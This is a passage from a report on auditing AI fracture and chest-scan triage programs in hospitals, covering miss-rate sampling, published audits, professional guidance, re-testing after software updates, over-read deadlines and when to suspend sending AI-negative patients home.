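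The average waiting time can mislead because it leaves out scans that nobody has read. If radiologists read 95 of 100 scans within a day and never open the other five, the average for completed over-reads is still no more than a day. The hospital should therefore also count the scans still unread after the deadline, which was the figure that mattered in Portsmouth.

The audit has to follow each recalled patient until a clinician has examined them or they have decided not to return, because counting telephone calls doesn't show that recalls worked. It should then record any change in treatment, such as a new cast or an operation. Someone with no part in running the AI should judge whether earlier treatment would have helped.

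### Why complaints and recalls understate the misses

Suppose a hospital sends 8,500 AI-negative patients home in a year, and 3% of them, or 255 people, have an injury. If radiologists find four in five of these injuries on the over-read, as the tests at Vestre Viken suggested, they catch 204 and overlook 51. Perhaps half of the 204 patients need to come back, and the others have small fractures that heal without treatment. A count of recalls would include only 102 of the AI's 255 misses. Complaints would reveal far fewer, because a patient whose sore wrist recovers in six weeks may never learn that it was broken.

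These shares are assumptions, but real counts can differ even more. In Milan, a register that relied on staff to fill in forms showed treatment changes at about one seventeenth of the rate in the hospital's earlier audit.

Lawsuits are an even worse guide to missed findings. In Radiology Business, the chief medical officer of vRad, an American company whose radiologists read scans remotely, describes an analysis of 220 malpractice claims from 2017 to 2020, or about five a month. The company's AI checks of signed reports now find about 40 overlooked lung clots a month, as well as other missed conditions. The article promotes the company's software, but the gap is too large to be explained by that bias.

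### How many scans to check

If a hospital re-reads 300 AI-negative scans and finds no misses, the upper 95% confidence limit on the miss rate is about 1%. With a true miss rate of 1%, the chance of finding no misses in 300 scans would be about 5% (0.99^300). For any reasonably large sample with no misses, dividing three by the number of scans gives nearly the same limit.

A limit of 1% would be reassuring for limbs, where about 3% of negative answers are wrong at ordinary settings, but it is less useful for chest X-rays. In Storey and colleagues' NHS test, one in 400 of the program's normal answers was a clinically significant miss. At that rate, almost half of samples of 300 would contain no such misses, so a hospital that found none could not tell a good chest program from one with three times as many serious misses.

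| What the hospital wants to show | AI-negative scans to check |
|---|---|
| The miss rate is below 1% (no misses found) | 300 |
| The miss rate is below 0.25% (no misses found) | 1,200 |
| The miss rate has risen from 3% to 6% | 750 before and 750 after |
| The miss rate has risen from 3% to 4% | 5,300 before and 5,300 after |

The last two rows give an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

The hospital also needs to audit enough scans of each body part. RBfracture was tested at three European hospitals, and at one of them it did much worse on wrists, hands and fingers than at the other two. AuntMinnie reports no significant difference in overall sensitivity, so an audit that combined all body parts could have missed the problem.

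Suppose the hospital with 8,500 negatives re-reads a random 10% of them. At a miss rate of 3%, it would find about 26 of the 255 injured patients and could estimate the miss rate at between 2.0% and 4.5%. But it would not find the other 230 or so injured patients, whereas a full over-read that catches four in five would find 204 of the 255. Hospitals can therefore use sampling to monitor the AI, but it does not protect each patient as a full over-read does.

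A hospital where radiologists read every scan can count the AI misses they caught by matching each AI result with the final report. It needs a sample only to find injuries that both the AI and the radiologist missed. In the example, 51 patients with such injuries are among about 8,300 scans that both called negative, so a second specialist would have to re-read 1,000 of these scans to find about six.

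### Audits that have mainly found radiologists' misses

The largest published audits look for disagreements between an AI and the radiologist's report. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024) examined 25,104 chest X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre in the Netherlands. One AI program analysed the images, and another program extracted the findings from the reports. In 5,289 cases (21.1%), the first program marked a finding that the report did not appear to mention.

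A radiologist employed by the vendor, Oxipit, reviewed all 5,289 cases in under five hours, at about three seconds each, and flagged 47 as clinically relevant misses. The hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 of them: 25 lung nodules or masses, six small pneumothoraces and four patches of consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material). They rejected the other 12, mostly because the finding was not clearly there.

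The hospitals had to review about 150 disagreements for each confirmed miss. Some flags arose only from vague wording, such as "known extensive disease". Three seconds is very little time to notice a faint nodule, so the reviewer may have dismissed some real misses. The study left out bedside X-rays, which are common for the sickest emergency patients.

An American health system ran a much narrower version of the same kind of check. *Cross-Check QA* (Chekmeyan, Baccei and Garwood, 2023) describes 111,674 urgent CT scans that Aidoc's programs had checked for bleeding in the skull, broken necks and lung clots. Software emailed the quality team when the AI was strongly positive, the radiologist's report was negative and nobody had opened the AI's result. This happened 46 times in two and a half years, and 26 of the patients had a finding that the radiologist had missed. In 85% of those cases,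 staff corrected the report and documented telling the clinicians within 24 hours.

The workload was tiny, but the third condition excluded every scan where the radiologist had seen the AI's alert and wrongly dismissed it. The 26 findings are therefore only some of those that the AI caught and the radiologists didn't report.

Both audits started from scans the AI had called positive, so neither could find a scan it had wrongly called negative. A hospital that sends AI-negative patients home needs an audit that starts from the scans the AI called negative.

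| | Report describes a finding | Report describes none |
|---|---|---|
| AI positive | They agree | Possible human miss, which the Dutch and American audits looked for |
| AI negative | Possible AI miss, which the reverse check looks for | Only an independent re-reading can find a miss |

In the reverse check, software searches the final reports of AI-negative scans for findings. If it runs every day, it can also identify patients who may need to be recalled, such as those who went home before the radiologist reported a fracture. It would not depend on a radiologist remembering to telephone or to add the case to an error list like Vestfold's. A person still has to confirm each case, since the software may misread a phrase such as "old healed fracture".

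Reviewing all disagreements between the AI and the radiologist, including scans that only the AI flagged, takes more work than reviewing only the AI-negative ones. In Budapest, Gurabi and colleagues counted 182 disagreements among 1,174 cases from November 2023. Only 71 of these were confirmed fractures that the radiologist found and BoneView missed. A hospital short of time should review the AI-negative disagreements first, because those patients may be at home without treatment.

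### What the professional bodies ask for

British guidance comes closest to describing the audit that AI-negative scans need. In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists gives two example protocols for pneumothorax. The simple one reviews only the X-rays that the AI flagged, so it can measure false alarms but not misses. The in-depth one searches all radiology reports for pneumothorax and examines cases where the AI and the report disagree in either direction, which yields the negative predictive value.

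The college says hospitals without text-search software can get equivalent assurance on a smaller scale from targeted manual review. That is true only if the review includes AI-negative scans, and the simple protocol leaves them out. Even the in-depth protocol counts a pneumothorax missed by both the AI and the radiologist as a correct negative, because it accepts the radiologist's report as the standard. Ideally, the college would use pathology or the patient's eventual outcome instead.

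It leaves sample sizes to each hospital. Its example of a warning sign is a rise in disagreements from 3% to 8% over two consecutive audits. With 50 X-rays in each audit, that would mean going from one or two disagreements to four, which could easily happen by chance. A hospital would need about 325 X-rays in each audit to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

The American College of Radiology (2026) announced that its council had approved the first practice parameter for imaging AI, a set of recommendations written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. The resolution text of the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* recommends testing a program on local scans before use, monitoring it continuously and recording when users accept or overrule it. Like its British counterpart, the college sets no sample sizes.

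The recommendations define a suitable user as a licensed physician who could do the same work without the AI. That would rule out the arrangement at Vestre Viken in Norway, where a radiographer sends patients home on the AI's answer. The recommendations are not a legal standard and don't apply in Norway, but an American hospital that copied Vestre Viken would depart from them.

The college also runs Assess-AI, a registry that compares AI results with radiology reports at many hospitals. According to the American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs*, a language model checks whether each anonymised report describes a particular finding, such as bleeding in the skull. The registry then calculates how often the AI result matches the report, and compares the hospital with others. Fees range from $1,500 to $12,500 depending on the hospital's size, plus $500 to register.

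Assess-AI, the American College of Radiology's registry, could help hospitals monitor AI for head CT, lung clots and pneumothorax. Its published list of uses doesn't include limb fractures, even though hospitals send AI-negative patients home most often after limb X-rays. It also treats the radiologist's report as correct, so it cannot reveal findings that both the AI and the radiologist missed. The college plans to link the registry to patients' electronic records to get a better standard for comparison, according to AuntMinnie's *Quality management needed for successful use of imaging AI* (2026).

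A certificate is weaker evidence than an audit result. According to AHRA, an American association of imaging managers, the American College of Radiology's ARCH-AI programme recognises hospitals that attest to having suitable oversight, testing and monitoring, but the certificate does not include a miss rate. The college's council has backed developing a full accreditation programme, which could be more demanding.

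In Europe, the manufacturer has most of the legal duty to monitor a program after sale, but hospitals are expected to help. A European Society of Radiology panel has issued 12 recommendations for doctors. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *12 key points to remember for AI deployment*, only 29% of the hospitals, departments and clinicians that use medical AI consider themselves familiar with the European rules on devices and their surveillance. In AuntMinnieEurope's *EU AI Act brings radiology AI oversight into daily practice*, Clemente García-Hidalgo, a doctor at a hospital in Murcia, argues that departments must be able to recognise when an AI performs poorly on their own patients, and that compliance on paper is not enough.

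These audits take staff time. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that AI has increased the workload in 37% of British radiology departments and made no difference in 56%. The college wants one national monitoring system, so that each hospital does not have to build its own and hospitals learn quickly of errors found elsewhere. Such a system would also collect samples faster, since ten hospitals could together collect in a month what one collects in most of a year.

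### Testing again after an update

A hospital's miss rate can change as soon as the vendor installs a new version. At Lillebaelt Hospital in Denmark, researchers ran two versions of the same fracture program on 193 hand and ankle examinations. *AI in diagnostic radiology* reports that accuracy rose from 82.4% to 93.3%.

| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Fractures missed, of 88 | 16 | 8 |
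| False alarms, of 105 without a fracture | 18 | 5 |
| Miss rate among negatives | 15.5% | 7.4% |

The improvement in overall accuracy was very unlikely to be due to chance, but much of it came from fewer false alarms. Missed fractures halved, though that difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.061). A hospital that looked only at accuracy would be too confident in the update, because the safety of AI-negative patients depends on how many fractures the AI misses. The miss rates are high partly because nearly half of the examinations showed a fracture.

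The reference standard was also imperfect. Reporting radiographers could see the older version's answer when they wrote the original reports. When they reviewed 15 cases in which the newer version disagreed with them, they changed their minds in eight. Some of these changes were probably real corrections, but the AI may have swayed the radiographers in others. People who settle disagreements for an audit should not know which answer came from the AI.

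This update seems to have helped, but the next could make the AI worse, and 193 examinations would be too few to detect a modest decline. Hospitals should therefore keep a fixed set of several hundred past X-rays, with injuries that specialists have confirmed, and test each new version on it before sending any patient home based on that version's result. The set must include injuries that the old version found as well as those it missed, because on missed injuries alone the new version could not do worse than the old one. After that, the new version should run in shadow mode on current patients, because a test on old images would not detect a fault in the hospital's connections.

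Changes to the imaging equipment can also change how many scans the AI flags. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast-screening site where an upgrade to the mammography software tripled the share of women that the AI flagged, to nearly half. Staff noticed at once. An upgrade that made a fracture program flag too few patients would be harder to notice, because waits would get shorter and the emergency department quieter, so nobody would have a reason to complain.

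*Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (2026) proposes automatic alerts for when the images or the AI's answers drift from their starting pattern. These alerts would catch that kind of sudden change without anyone re-reading a scan but, like Vestre Viken's monthly shares, they cannot replace a count of misses.

### Deadlines for the over-read

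The evidence shows which scans can wait, but not exactly how long. The deadlines below are therefore judgements, each given with the relevant evidence.

| Scan | Latest over-read | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Head CT | Before the patient leaves | Programs miss bleeds that can kill within hours |
| Hip, pelvis or a child's elbow | Before the patient leaves | One program found only 68% of a serious type of elbow fracture; for hips, the reasoning is clinical |
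| Other limb X-rays | The next day, weekends included | In Milan, no patient corrected the next morning needed an unplanned operation |
| Chest X-ray after an injury or for breathlessness | Before the patient leaves | No study of delay; a pneumothorax can worsen within hours |
| Other chest X-rays | Within a few days | Getting reports 13 hours sooner did not clearly speed up lung cancer diagnosis in England |

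The deadline for limb scans has the strongest evidence, although an orthopaedist had examined the patients in Milan. The English chest trial compared delays of one or two days, so it does not show that a delay of weeks is safe.

When a scan reaches its reading deadline, the worklist should move it to the top and alert a named radiologist. If the hospital can't staff weekends, it should set the deadline in hours so that public holidays can't extend it.

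### Who recalls the patient and what to log

The Royal College of Radiologists wants each hospital to name a person responsible for monitoring its AI. That person can follow the statistics but can't telephone every patient, so the hospital should also assign recalls to a role that somebody fills on every shift, with a deputy. Each case should stay open until a clinician has seen the patient. If nobody answers the telephone, the rules should state when to contact the GP or a relative, or send a letter. These recommendations about recalls are mostly judgement, although the American CT audit shows that a message to a dedicated team can lead to quick corrections.

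The log should include the AI's score and software version, the reason for any decision against the AI, and the times of the AI's answer, the patient's departure and the over-read. It should also record who opened the AI's answer, which the hospitals in Kolding-Vejle and Budapest did not do. This is technically possible, since Chekmeyan and colleagues used such a record to select their cases. But the record cannot prove that the person who opened the answer studied it.

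A scan that the AI never analysed needs its own entry in the log, or staff may mistake a missing answer for a negative one. The draft second edition of the Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows* would require a message when the analysis is complete and a statement of which abnormalities the AI looked for. The college also wants AI answers ready before a radiologist starts reading, but hidden from trainees at first. Blinded over-reading would hide them at first from every radiologist, not only trainees.

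### When to stop sending patients home

The Royal College of Radiologists lists temporarily suspending the AI as one possible response when sensitivity falls or disagreement rises. The American College of Radiology asks practices to decide in advance who can take a program offline. It suggests stop rules mainly for children's scans, such as stopping if staff keep overruling the AI. Neither college gives a miss rate at which to stop, and no trial has compared stop rules.

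A hospital can at least choose an alarm limit whose false-alarm rate it can predict. Suppose it checks 300 AI-negative limb X-rays a month, normally finds nine misses (3%), and sets the limit at 16. Chance alone would cause a false alarm in about one month in 50. If the true miss rate doubled to 6%, the count would reach the limit in about seven months out of ten, so the hospital would usually catch the doubling within two months. A rise to 4% would trigger the alarm in only about one month in seven. To catch smaller rises like this, the hospital would have to combine the counts from several months.

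A hospital should stop the scheme, without waiting for statistics, after events such as an AI answer attached to the wrong patient, an unannounced update, or a death or serious disability following a false negative. It should also stop the scheme if radiologists fall behind the deadline for over-reads. The AI may be working as well as ever, but patients no longer have the timely second read that made it reasonable to send them home.

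A hospital that suspends the scheme can keep using the AI to find fractures, while AI-negative patients wait for a doctor as they did before. It can also suspend the scheme only for the affected group, such as knees or one brand of X-ray machine. In an illustrative case from the Royal College of Radiologists, a triage program unsuited to children left a scan showing a child's brain bleed unread for hours. The department kept the program for adults and moved every child's head CT to the top of the list.

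British hospitals should also report adverse incidents to the medical devices regulator, independently of the vendor. The college's definition of an adverse incident includes any event that affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Taken literally, that covers most of the 204 missed injuries in the example, so one hospital would file about four reports a week. The regulator would probably learn more from a monthly total, with individual reports for patients who were harmed.
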